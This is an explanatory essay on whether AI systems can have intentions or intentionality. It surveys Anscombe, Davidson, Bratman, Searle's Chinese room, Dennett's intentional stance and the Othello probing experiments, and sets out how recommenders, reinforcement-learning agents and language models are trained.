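# Whether Artificial Systems Can Have Intentions, and How They Compare with Lawmakers and Users

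## Intention, intentionality and the systems in question

An intention is a state that settles what its holder will do and guides the action. A woman who intends to catch the 8.15 train sets an alarm, leaves the house in time and walks to the station. Philosophers have argued about intentions since Aristotle, and criminal courts rely on them to tell murder from accident. Since the 1950s engineers have built machines that people describe in similar terms, saying that a chess program is trying to win the queen, that a video site wants them to keep watching, or that a chatbot meant to mislead them. Philosophers of mind and action, and more recently computer scientists and legal scholars, ask whether such sentences are ever literally true of an artificial system and what would make them true.

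In the *Discourse on the Method*, Descartes allowed that a machine might imitate speech but thought it inconceivable that one could arrange words into a fitting answer to whatever people said in front of it. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) opens with that passage because language models now appear to do what he ruled out. Researchers still disagree about whether the same system is intelligent or merely matches patterns, and Millière and Buckner trace much of the disagreement to words like "reasoning" and "understanding", which different authors use in different ways. "Intention" is also such a word, and it is easily confused with "intentionality", which means something else.

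### Aboutness

The similar word "intentionality" is the philosopher's term for being about something or directed at something. A belief about Paris, a hope for rain and a fear of dogs all have it. The word goes back to the Latin *tendere*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* compares the mind to a bow that can aim its arrows at different targets.

Franz Brentano, a German philosopher and psychologist, brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874. On the encyclopedia's reading, two famous paragraphs of his contain three theses:

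1. Mental states such as loving, judging and desiring point at things other than themselves.
2. The objects they point at have "intentional inexistence". Scholars still dispute the phrase. It may mean that the object exists inside the mind, or that the mind can point at what does not exist, or both.
3. All mental states have intentionality, and nothing else does.

The puzzle behind the inexistence thesis is that a reader can love Anna Karenina, who never existed, whereas Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if both of them exist. The claim that intentionality is the mark of the mental (often just called "Brentano's thesis") has larger consequences for machines. If it is true, any machine with states that really are about things has a mind.

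Many philosophers reject the thesis that all mental states, and only mental states, are about something. Some deny that pains and moods are about anything. Others think that mindless things can have a modest sort of aboutness. Fred Dretske argued that a device carries information about a property whenever a law of nature ties the device's state to that property, so a compass needle has some degree of intentionality with respect to the north. On this account, machines can have aboutness easily, perhaps too easily. Beliefs can be false, and it is hard to explain falsehood in terms of a lawful correlation.

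Every intention has intentionality, but most states with intentionality are not intentions. Suppose Tom believes that the bakery on the corner closes at six. His belief has intentionality because it is about the bakery, and the bakery's hours make it true or false. It is not an intention, since it does not commit him to doing anything. If he also intends to buy bread there this evening, that intention is about the bakery too, but it leads him to set out before six. The word's history has added to the confusion between the two. Jeremy Bentham used "intentionality" to distinguish intentional actions from unintentional ones, as the encyclopedia article *Intentionality* records, and Edmund Husserl, a student of Brentano's, later gave it its present sense.

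So a good argument that some state inside a language model represents Paris doesn't settle whether the model intends anything. The state could represent Paris even if the model had no intentions.

### Three uses of "intention", and the question "Why?"

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which is behind much of the modern debate, begins with three uses of the word. A person can have an intention for the future, as when Mary intends to bake a cake on Saturday. A person can act with an intention, as when Mary buys eggs on Thursday with the intention of baking. A person can also act intentionally, as Mary does when she puts the eggs in her basket, but not when she knocks over a stack of tins by accident. Anscombe thought it implausible that the word has three meanings here. A theory of intention therefore has to explain how the three uses are related, and a claim that a machine "has intentions" should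 specify which one it concerns.

For Anscombe, an action is intentional if a certain sense of "Why?" applies to it, namely the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting. In her example, among the extracts in the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe’s Intention*, someone who knocks a cup off a table and explains that a face at the window made him jump gives a cause rather than a reason. "He killed my father" also mentions something in the past, but as an answer to "Why did you kill him?" it gives a reason. The agent can reject the question by answering "I didn't know I was doing that" or by explaining that the movement was involuntary. Answering "No particular reason" does not reject it, and people who doodle do so intentionally.

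The test picks out an action under a description. A man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that the plank belongs to Smith, although sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same action. Anscombe's best-known case is a man who moves his arm up and down to work a pump, which refills the water supply of a house, which poisons the people inside. If asked why he is moving his arm, he says that he is pumping. If asked why he is pumping, he says that he is refilling the tank, and further questions lead to the poisoning. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, points out that this order reverses the one in which an agent reasons from an end to the means. The man's arm also casts an odd shadow on the rockery, but if asked why he is doing that, he can reply that he had no idea he was.

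In a harder version, the man knows about the poison but says he does not care, because he is only doing his job. Anscombe held that this reply is not one of the answers that mark an action as intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) instead describes him as poisoning the household intentionally, even though he does not intend to. Lawyers use the term "oblique intent" for the state of mind of someone who acts knowing that a side effect is virtually certain. The concept matters a good deal when machines produce side effects that somebody foresaw.

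O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, describes Anscombe's approach as strikingly social, and that feature makes it awkward to apply to machines. A thermostat cannot reply to the question "Why?", while a language model replies fluently to almost any such question. But Anscombe's agent has a special standing to answer because he knows what he is doing without observing himself. A machine's answer would seem to count only if it has a similar connection with whatever produced the act, and fluency does not establish one. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the reasoning some models write out before an answer can be invalid, or even nonsense, even when the answer is correct.

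### Belief, desire and the direction of fit

Anscombe also supplied the standard illustration of how beliefs differ from desires. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose the man has margarine in his basket. If his own list has butter on it instead, the mistake is in the basket, and he should go back to the shelf. If the detective's list has butter on it instead, the mistake is in the list, and the detective should correct it.

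Building on this in 1983, John Searle distinguished two directions of fit. A belief is a state of taking something to be so, and like the detective's list it should change to match the world. A desire is a state of favouring some outcome, and like the shopper's list it is satisfied when the world changes to match it. Philosophers use "desire" broadly enough to cover the grudging wish to do one's duty, but they require some tendency to act. As Anscombe put it, "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get".

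The shopper's list and the detective's list may match word for word, so the words alone do not show whether a list is meant to guide the purchases or record them. That depends on how each person uses it. Similarly, an engineer who finds a pattern inside a machine that stands for "the user clicks" does not yet know whether the system uses it as a forecast or as a target.

Intentions have the same direction of fit as desires. On most accounts this distinguishes them from beliefs, although some philosophers hold that an intention is a special kind of belief about what one is going to do. Direction of fit does not explain how an intention differs from a mere desire, and two answers to that question have shaped the discussion.

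Donald Davidson's 1963 account did without a separate state of intention. Someone acts for a reason when she has a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and believes that her action is of that kind, and when this pair, her "primary reason", causes the action. In his example, which the University of Notre Dame's *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* discusses, a man flips a switch to light a room and unknowingly alerts a burglar. He flips the switch intentionally, because he wanted light and believed that flipping it would produce light. He does not alert the burglar intentionally, because he had no such attitude and belief about alerting one. Davidson insisted on causation because people often have several reasons for an action but act on only one of them. On his view, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* explains, the reason they act on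 is the one that caused the action. But causation alone is not enough. Suppose a man intends to shake as a signal to his accomplice, and the intention makes him so nervous that he shakes. His intention caused the shaking, but he did not shake intentionally. Critics have asked ever since what the right kind of causation is, and anyone who applies Davidson's account to software faces the same question.

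Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that intentions do not reduce to beliefs and desires. Davidson had conceded by 1978 that people can intend to do things they have taken no steps towards, such as reviewing a book they have yet to open, and he tried to identify the intention with an all-out judgement that the action is desirable. Bratman replied that one can choose between two equally good options without judging either to be better. An intention is not simply the strongest desire either. At eleven o'clock a man may want cake at lunch more than anything else on the menu and still regard the matter as open. Once he intends to have it, he stops weighing the options and works out how to get to the café. For Bratman, intentions are "conduct-controlling" attitudes that resist reconsideration and feed into further planning, and a combination of belief and desire need not do either. If he is right,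 finding belief-like and desire-like states in a machine is not enough to show that it has intentions.

A minority of philosophers who follow Anscombe deny that intention is a mental state. Michael Thompson holds that to intend to do something is already to be on the way to doing it, even if one has barely begun. On Davidson's and Bratman's accounts, one would look for a machine's intentions in its inner states and what those states cause, while on Thompson's one would look at the structure of what the machine is in the middle of doing.

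### Original and derived intentionality

A map of Lisbon is about Lisbon because a mapmaker drew its lines to stand for streets and travellers read them that way. The written sentence "The bridge is closed" also gets its meaning from people. Philosophers call this *derived* intentionality, or aboutness that a thing has because people use it or interpret it in a certain way. A driver's belief that the bridge is closed seems different, because nobody has to interpret the driver for the belief to be about the bridge. Aboutness that a thing has in its own right is called *original* intentionality.

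Proneness to error does not separate original from derived intentionality, since the map and the driver may both be wrong about a bridge that the city pulled down last year. Some philosophers doubt that there is a sharp line between the two kinds. Daniel Dennett rejects one because, he argues, original intentionality is itself a product of natural selection, which would put brains closer to artefacts than they first appear.

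Almost everyone can accept that a language model's printed output has derived intentionality, since English speakers can read it. The dispute is over whether anything in the machine has intentionality that does not depend on readers. Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who follows rules for symbols he cannot read, is the most famous argument that running a program is never enough to produce it.

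### Four kinds of system

Much of the confusion about machine intention comes from talking about "AI" as if it were one thing. Four kinds of system come up often, and "learned" means something different in each. In all four, a learning procedure adjusts numbers inside the system (often called weights or parameters) to improve a score, the *training objective*, but the systems differ in what the numbers describe and what the score rewards.

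**A click-predicting recommender** decides which videos or posts a person sees next. Its core is a model that takes in facts about a user and an item and returns a probability *p* that the user will click. Engineers train it on logs of past displays, where *y* = 1 marks a click and *y* = 0 marks none. A usual score to minimise is

−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)].

If the model gives a click a probability of 0.9 and the user clicks, the penalty is about 0.11; if the user does not click, it is about 2.3. Confident mistakes receive the largest penalties, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make them rarer. "Learned" here means that the predictions now match the record of what people clicked on. In the simplest design the learning stops there, and a rule that an engineer wrote by hand sorts the items by *p*, from highest to lowest. The learned part resembles the detective's list,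 and the sorting rule introduces the push towards clicks.

**A reinforcement-learning agent** learns by acting. At each step it observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. What it learns is a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and the training objective is the expected sum of rewards over time,

E[*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …],

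where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Take a simulated car that earns a point for reaching a parking bay and loses ten for hitting a pedestrian. After many trials, steering movements that tended to lead to points have become more probable. That is all "learned" has to mean in this case. The reward goes to the procedure that adjusts the policy, and once training is over an engineer can switch it off while the car parks as before. Some agents also learn to estimate future reward, or build a model of their surroundings and plan with it, but many do neither. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, remarks that modern agents of this type have no explicitly modelled beliefs or reasoning, so that an observer can only infer their intentions, and only with some degree of probability.

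**A language model** learns to predict text. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each position it computes

*P*(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

the probability of every possible next token given the ones before. After "To be or not to", a trained model gives "be" a high probability. To write, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. Millière and Buckner describe the training as two stages. In *pretraining* the model practises prediction on text that often runs to trillions of words, and the result can continue a passage plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In *posttraining* developers train it further on sample conversations, and then on people's rankings of its responses, to favour answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. The most advanced models also learn at this stage to write out steps of reasoning before they answer.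 "Learned" thus covers both the regularities that help to predict human writing and the habits that human judges preferred.

The argument that a language model only predicts the next word, and so cannot reason or intend, commits what Millière and Buckner call the *redescription fallacy*. It overlooks the model's later training and mistakes the objective that shaped the system for a full account of what the system does. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake of assuming that a system has its training objective as a goal. A recommender scored on clicks need not have clicks as a goal of its own, just as people need not all be trying to maximise their number of descendants even though natural selection favoured ancestors who left many.

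**An agent built from a language model** runs the model inside a loop of ordinary software. The software sends the model a task, a record of what has happened so far and a list of tools, such as a web search or a program that runs code. The model returns text, and the software treats some of that text as a command, carries it out, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. Many of these agents also keep a memory, which may just be a file of notes. An agent can therefore have "learned" something in two senses. The model's weights carry what it learned in training, and in most such agents they stay fixed while the agent works. What the agent learns while working goes into the notes. If it writes down on Monday that a client prefers trains, it can book a train on Friday with its weights unchanged. It is also unclear what would have the intention, if anything does, because the plan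 may be in a text file, the model may supply each next step, and the persistence may come from a loop that a programmer wrote.

### Aboutness, intending and wanting

Arguments over these systems often run three questions together.

The question of intentionality is whether any of the machine's states are about anything, and the interesting version asks about original intentionality. Evidence on it comes from inside the system. In one line of work that Millière and Buckner describe, researchers erased information about singular and plural from a language model's internal activity. The model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects, so it had evidently been using that information. On many theories, such use is part of what it takes for a state to represent something, though most also require a standard by which the state could be wrong. The experiment has no bearing on whether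 the model intends to write grammatical sentences.

To intend something, a machine needs more than states with content. On Davidson's early account, an attitude and a belief must cause the behaviour in the right way. On Bratman's account, something must settle what the system will do and hold it to that plan. A recommender system could predict clicks perfectly without meeting either condition. An agent that writes itself a plan and is still following it days later is a better candidate, at least on the surface.

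To want something, in the sense used here, is to have a state of one's own that favours an outcome and adjusts one's behaviour towards it. People disagree about how much is required for a state to be one's own. Patrick Butlin, as Millière and Buckner report his view, counts a system as an agent if it can learn to choose outputs for their value in reaching a goal over several steps. Many agents built from language models arguably meet this condition. To have desires, in his view, a system must also use its goals in practical reasoning and have acquired a coherent set of them through learning. Most language-model agents get their goals from their designers, so on this view they lack desires.

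Butlin's stricter standard for wanting creates a difficulty for anyone who claims that a machine intends things but wants nothing. Philosophers of action mostly agree that anyone who intends to do something wants to do it, at least in the thin sense in which a reluctant guest wants to go to a party she has decided to attend. In that sense, a machine that intends to do something also wants to do it. Anyone who claims that it intends without wanting must therefore use a richer sense of wanting, like Butlin's, and explain why that sense is the one that matters.

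## The view that machines have only the intentionality people give them

Some philosophers think they can settle whether machines have intentions without choosing a theory of intention. Every intention is about something. If nothing inside a machine is about anything in its own right, the machine has intentions only in the way a recipe has instructions, because people wrote it and read it. John Searle argued for this view with his Chinese room thought experiment.

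### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, used the example of a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate it say no, although the story leaves this out. Schank's program could do the same because it had general information about restaurants. Searle accepted such programs as tools for studying the mind, but objected to what he called "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands the story and that the program explains how people understand it.

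John Searle imagined himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching characters by shape alone and handing certain characters back. Unknown to him, they call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call what he hands back answers. Once the rules are good enough, his answers read like a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English about English stories, and to an outsider both sets of answers look equally good. But he understands only the English stories.

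The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. The man runs the program, since he carries out every step that a computer would.
2. He does not understand Chinese.
3. If running the program were enough for understanding Chinese, anything that ran it would understand Chinese.
4. So running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle's argument doesn't depend on the details of Schank's program, so he concluded that no program is sufficient by itself for intentionality. A program has syntax, which is a set of rules for handling shapes, but no semantics to connect those shapes with hamburgers. He wrote that any intentionality computers appear to have is "solely in the minds of those who program them and ...".

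The argument applies to a language model as much as to Schank's program, because the man could in principle do the model's multiplications on paper. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) estimates that doing the training by hand as well would take him about 4 × 10¹⁷ years, which is some thirty million times the age of the universe. That doesn't refute Searle, but it is a reason to be careful with intuitions about a man and some bits of paper.

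### The whole system, and the robot

The most common objection to Searle's argument is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that perhaps the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The system would then be a part of him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so neither would the system.

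This answer is inadequate because a part of a person can do things that the person cannot. Someone's immune system, for example, may distinguish this year's influenza from last year's when she has no idea which one she has caught. Similarly, something inside the man might understand Chinese even though he does not.

Searle also argued that the part of the man that handles English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese knows only that one squiggle follows another. He asked what reason anyone has, besides its good answers, to think the Chinese part understands. Stomachs also have inputs and outputs, and at some level of description they process information, but nobody thinks they understand anything. The challenge is fair, because someone who believes that the system understands ought to be able to point to something inside it that a stomach lacks.

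Others reply that the program needs a body. If the computer were in a robot with a camera and limbs that could walk about and hammer nails, they argue, its symbols would be connected to the things they stand for. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* links this reply to causal theories of reference, on which a word or thought is about whatever stands in the right causal relation to it. Searle pointed out that anyone who gives this reply concedes that handling symbols is not enough, since the robot adds causal relations with the outside world. He then imagined himself inside the robot, where some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera and some of those he hands back move the arms, though he doesn't know this. He does not see what is in front of the robot, he does not intend to move its arm, and in his view the robot doesn't intend to either.

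The concession matters, but the rest of the answer is weaker. On a causal theory, a symbol can be about a hammer because hammers reliably produce it, whether or not a clerk inside the robot has heard of hammers. Searle points out that the clerk is ignorant, but this counts against the theory only if the clerk is the one who has to understand, which is the point in dispute.

### What the argument shows if it succeeds

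The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that Searle's target was functionalism, the view that a state's causal role makes it the mental state it is, whatever material plays that role. If his argument works, running a program is never enough by itself for understanding or any other intentional state. Machines could still think, and Searle said that they obviously can, because people are machines that think. He thought that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours would think too. A computer might also conceivably have intentionality because of something other than its program.

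Searle needed a further doctrine, *biological naturalism*, to get from the Chinese room to the claim that actual computers lack intentionality. It holds that brains produce intentionality through their physical and chemical causal powers, much as plants produce sugar by photosynthesis, and that anything else with intentionality must have powers equal to the brain's. He illustrated it with a man who opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes, where each connection stands for a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The pipes reproduce the pattern of neural firings but, he thought, none of the brain's power to produce understanding. He allowed that Martians might have minds made of different stuff and called this an empirical question. However, he did not identify which powers matter, so the doctrine provides no way to test whether a chip has them.

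Someone can deny that a machine has states with content of their own and still accept that its sentences have meaning. If an ant crawling on a beach happens to trace the words "Nero played while Rome burned", it has not used them to say anything. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, thinks that language models differ from the ant even if they have no mental states, because their words depend on a language that already has meanings. On this middle view, a model can produce a meaningful promise without intending to keep it.

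### Needs of its own

Searle looked for the missing ingredient in the brain. Philosophers in the *enactive* tradition look for it in the activity by which living things keep themselves going. Barandiaran and Almendros hold that an agent must meet three conditions:

- **Individuality.** It produces or at least sustains itself, and in doing so separates itself from its surroundings.
- **Normativity.** Things go well or badly for it by standards that arise from this self-maintenance.
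- **Interactional asymmetry.** It is the source of its dealings with the environment, and regulates them by those standards.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism builds the membrane that encloses it. Sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it without anyone assigning those values, and it adjusts its swimming accordingly. The last condition is needed because a patient's own needs can be served by a nurse's care, even though it is the nurse who is acting.

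A language model does badly by these standards. Engineers and power stations maintain it, its training objective comes from outside, and a wrong answer does not threaten its existence. It also does nothing until a prompt arrives, although Barandiaran and Almendros grant that software which lets a model rewrite its own instructions brings it closer to being a source of its behaviour. They explain its apparent purpose by saying that its intentionality is derived twice over. The training texts got their meaning from people, and the model gets its own from the texts. They speak of a third order of derivation when the model's written-out reasoning shapes its next words.

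If they are right, models have no intentions, since only agents intend things. Their account also goes beyond Searle's by specifying what is missing. Part of their evidence is shaky, however. They write that a model never realises its mistakes unless somebody prompts it, but they also report that newer reasoning models often have self-evaluation built in.

A more serious doubt is whether standards of success have to come from self-maintenance, since people go on hunger strike. Barandiaran and Almendros answer that human beings also maintain a network of habits, and that an identity such as being a philosopher sets standards that go beyond biological needs. But if a self-sustaining pattern of habits can set standards, it is no longer obvious that only a living body could support such a pattern. Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that, on a computational theory of mind, it is hard to deny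 that language models are agents. Their argument will mainly persuade people who already think that agency begins with staying alive.

### Sampling and choosing

When a language model writes, each step ends in a lottery. The network gives every possible next token *i* a score *zᵢ*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities by the rule

*P*(*i*) = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*),

where *T*, the "temperature", controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. Suppose a travel assistant is about to name a way of getting to Leeds, and "train", "bus" and "car" have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1 their chances are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. At 0.5, the train's chance rises to about 87 per cent. If the draw comes out as "bus", it is natural to say that the assistant chose the bus.

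Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that language models do not make commitments, which he considers necessary for moral responsibility. A person who deceives someone can be blamed because he has committed himself to a course of action, while a person who hurts someone during an epileptic seizure has made no such commitment. To make a commitment, an agent needs states that mean something to it and the ability to take an action as its own. Keshet denies that language models have either, and says that randomness cannot make up for this, because a random draw makes an output unpredictable without giving it an author.

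Keshet is right that the random sampling of tokens is not a will. Engineers can turn it off by always taking the token with the highest score, and no one would think they had removed a will. But for the same reason, the sampling can't count against the model. If a model chooses anything, it does so in the computation that produces the scores. To rule that out, Keshet relies on Searle and on the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's question of how symbols defined only by other symbols could acquire a meaning of their own. Keshet also states that sampling plays no part in training. That is true of pretraining, but when developers train a model on people's rankings of its responses, the model first has to generate those responses by sampling.

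His conclusion also concerns responsibility, which requires more than intention does. A two-year-old who hides a biscuit under a cushion intends to hide it, but people don't hold her responsible for it as they would an adult. So a machine that could not be responsible for anything might still have intentions.

### Knowing what one is doing

Anscombe claimed that people who act intentionally know what they are doing without observing themselves, which gives a more exact idea of what makes an action the agent's own. Tom, walking to the bakery, knows he is going to buy bread without watching where his feet take him. A neighbour behind him might work it out from the time of day and his empty bag. Anscombe called knowledge like Tom's *practical knowledge* and, following Aquinas, described it as "the cause of what it understands". It is like a shopper's list, which guides what he buys, rather than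 a detective's record of his purchases. If Tom absent-mindedly walks into the butcher's, the mistake is therefore in what he did.

Her claim could be used to argue that machines do not act intentionally. A machine that reports "I am booking a train" either reads this from a record of its operations, which puts it in the neighbour's position, or is only guessing, by producing a sentence that fits the conversation so far. Neither is practical knowledge, so on this argument the machine is not booking the train intentionally.

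Both halves of this are open to question. Davidson described a man who presses hard as he writes, trying to make ten legible carbon copies. He doesn't know whether he is succeeding, but if he is, he is making them intentionally. Anscombe herself allowed that animals have intentions even though they cannot express them. A cat stalking a bird, for example, cannot report what it is doing. The claim that a machine can only observe or guess what it is doing is also too simple. When an agent built from a language model writes "book the train" in its notes and then books it because of the note, the note helps bring about what it describes. People do something similar when they check their own shopping lists, and they are not merely observing themselves. The difference may be that Tom would still know what he was doing if he lost the list. Experiments could partly answer whether a model has any comparable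 access to its own states.

### A coin machine in Panama

The case against machines depends on the contrast between original and derived intentionality. Dennett's attack on that contrast began with a vending machine.

The machine sells soft drinks in the United States. When someone inserts a quarter, it goes into a certain internal state and accepts the coin. Now and then a worthless metal slug puts it into the same state. People call that an error only because the owners want quarters. Considered on its own, the machine detects discs of a certain weight, size and material. For some years American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboa from the same stock as the quarter, and standard vending machines could not tell the two coins apart. If the machine is shipped to Panama and a drinks company there picks it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, the state that used to mean "quarter" now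 means "quarter-balboa", and accepting an American quarter becomes the error, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

So far Searle could agree, since the case is a clear example of derived intentionality. Dennett then asked the reader to imagine wanting to see the twenty-fifth century, when the only way to do so is to sleep in a capsule until 2401. A fixed building might end up in the path of a motorway, so the sleeper builds a giant robot to carry the capsule around. The robot has to find energy, recognise danger and make its own plans, since its owner will be unconscious. Other sleepers have the same idea, so it must also compete and bargain with their robots. It may set itself projects that last a century, and another robot may persuade it not to protect its owner.

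Dennett argued that if the robot's plans have only derived intentionality because somebody built it to serve a purpose, then so do ours. Biologists describe organisms as survival machines that natural selection shaped for the benefit of their genes. Human aims can depart from that original purpose, as the robot's can from its owner's, but humans and the robot were both shaped to serve a purpose that was not their own.

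The comparison does not remove the distinction. A map is about Lisbon because people who already have thoughts about Lisbon use it that way. Natural selection has no thoughts, as Dennett himself insisted. Tom's belief about the bakery may exist because of a long history of selection, but it does not depend on anyone's use or interpretation to be about the bakery, so it still has original intentionality.

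The comparison does undermine the idea that being made for a purpose disqualifies a thing from having original intentionality. If states can come to be about the world through a process that involves no interpreter, the distinction between original and derived intentionality no longer matches the one between organisms and artefacts. The vending machine's intentionality is still derived, but the robot that gets by for centuries while its owner sleeps has a good claim to the original kind, and many possible machines fall between the two. Dretske, who accepted the distinction between original and derived intentionality, told Dennett that an artefact could acquire original intentionality by learning, though it could not have it when it left the workshop. Jerry Fodor, another philosopher of mind who accepted the distinction, objected that nothing marks the point at which learning ends and meanings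 become fixed.

Dennett went further. He thought that when two readings of a state are both well supported, there is no further fact about which is correct. A frog, for example, will snap at a lead pellet as readily as at a fly. One can say that its eye signalled "fly" and was wrong, or that it signalled "small dark moving thing" and was right. Dennett thought the same was true of people. Accepting this would leave little of the distinction between original and derived intentionality, but Searle and Fodor rejected it because it seems to imply that there is no fact about what people are thinking. Searle can also resist the comparison at an earlier point. On his view a brain has intentionality because of its present causal powers, however it came by them, so its origins do not settle whether it has any.

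### A board inside a network

A machine's states might get their content by doing what contentful states do in animals. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the conditions set by the main theories of representation. Their central example is an experiment by Li and colleagues with Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board.

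Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or a description of the board. It learned to continue the lists with moves that were usually legal, although there are far too many possible games to memorise. To find out how, the researchers trained *probes*, which are separate, simpler networks, to predict whether each square was black, white or empty from the model's internal activity alone. The probes were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time.

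This doesn't yet show that the model represents the board, because its activity might merely preserve the list of moves, and the probe might have learned the rules and computed the board from that list. So the researchers edited the activity the probe relied on, as if a disc had changed colour. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced that board. The model was therefore using the information that the probe had found.

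Editing the Othello network partly meets Searle's challenge to point to something beyond good answers, because the effect of an edit does not depend on how anyone describes the network. An observer can describe a stomach as processing information about the stock market, but she cannot change a "price" inside it and watch the digestion respond accordingly.

Theories differ on what else a state needs in order to represent something. Dretske required it to carry information, and the probes are evidence that the network's states do. Fodor required it to cause behaviour, and the edits are evidence for that. He also required it to do so in patterns that resemble ordinary reasoning, for which the evidence is mixed. Lin and colleagues later suggested that the Othello network gets from board to move by thousands of one-off rules rather than a few principles. Other language models have learned that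 A is B but failed to infer that B is A.

Structural theories require the relations among internal states to mirror the relations among the things they represent. GPT-3, which was trained only on text, could match the names of blue shades to computer colour codes after seeing examples only for reds. Gurnee and Tegmark found that the activity place names produced in another model, Llama 2, could be laid out to resemble a world map. Teleosemantics holds that content depends on the function for which something was selected, and Goldstein and Levinstein add that training plays the role of natural selection in this view. They accept that many of these conditions come in degrees and that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them slightly.

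It is less clear what the states are about. A language model has never seen a cat, but Goldstein and Levinstein point out that cats cause people to write about cats and that this writing shapes the model. A thing can also represent something that did not cause it. A barometer indicates a coming storm because falling pressure causes both the reading and the storm. For Othello, though, they concede that the rules work like a grammar that permits some sequences of moves and forbids others. The network's "black disc on D3" might be about a disc or only about which moves can come next. Experiments on the network alone may not settle which, just as examining the vending machine would not reveal whether its state was about quarters or balboas. Still, the case that the states have some kind of content is strong, and considerably stronger than any Searle had to answer in 1980.

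### From content to intention

Even if the network represents the board, that does not show that it intends to win. It was trained to predict the next move in the record, whichever colour was ahead, and the experiment gives no evidence of a state that favours black or white. Its internal board resembles the detective's list. A player who intends to take a corner also represents the board, but she has decided to take the corner and chooses her moves to that end.

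Goldstein and Levinstein explain that almost every theory of belief and desire requires dispositions to act as well as representations. They ask whether a chatbot's outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them, and after looking at how models behave in games, they call the evidence suggestive but not decisive. Keshet describes the kind of instability that would count against that explanation, in which a model says in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and in another justifies breaking them. Both answers may draw on the same rich representation of what a promise is, but that representation alone would not make the model disposed to keep one.

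## The view that a system has intentions if they best explain what it does

Interpretationists begin with behaviour, whereas Searle looked for intentionality in the powers of the brain and the researchers who edited the Othello network looked for it in the network's internal activity. Interpretationists hold that people ascribe beliefs, desires and intentions to explain and predict what others do, and that a system has these states when ascribing them explains and predicts its behaviour well. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) say that a system has these states if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They stress that the view does not require the system to be conscious or intelligent. The view also does not require a particular part inside the system that holds the intention.

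### One chess move, predicted three ways

Daniel Dennett, the best-known interpretationist, distinguished three "stances" that someone can take to predict a thing's behaviour. Suppose a chess program is playing White and the material is level. Black's knight has just attacked White's undefended queen, which has one safe square to move to.

From the *physical stance*, an engineer would take the state of every transistor and use the laws of physics to work out what the circuits will do, including which pixels will light up to display the move. This works for any object in principle, but for a computer it would take her longer than her lifetime.

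From the *design stance*, she reads the program and assumes that it runs as written. Suppose it considers each legal move *m* and each reply *r*, adds up the value of White's pieces minus Black's in the position that results, *V*(*m*, *r*), and plays

*m*\* = argmaxₘ minᵣ *V*(*m*, *r*),

the move whose worst outcome is the best available. If a queen counts nine and a pawn one, leaving the queen where it is scores −9. Using it to grab a defended pawn scores −8, and retreating to the safe square scores 0. The program will retreat, and the engineer can predict this without knowing anything about transistors.

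When she takes the *intentional stance*, she doesn't need the code either. She treats the program as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act on both. She reasons that it wants to win and can see the knight, so it will save its queen. A child can make this prediction, even about a program that nobody could work through by hand.

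The easier predictions are also more likely to be wrong. If a programmer misplaced a minus sign and the program now favors moves that lose its pieces, the intentional stance gives the wrong prediction and the engineer has to check the code. If the processor is overheating, the code won't help her much and she needs the physics.

### Real patterns

A false description can still give useful predictions. Sailors, for example, can navigate by supposing that the stars turn round the Earth. If intentions were a useful fiction of this kind, interpretationism would only tell people when to talk as if machines had them. Dennett denied that intentions are merely useful fictions, and his argument depends on what he called "real patterns".

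In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) explain the idea with the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are, and every other cell is off. A "glider" is a group of five cells that re-forms itself one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. On an otherwise empty grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, a complete record of 400 steps takes 400 million bits. The description "A glider starts in the top left corner and heads down and right" takes one line, and a reader can work out from it that after 400 steps the glider will be 100 cells across and 100 down.

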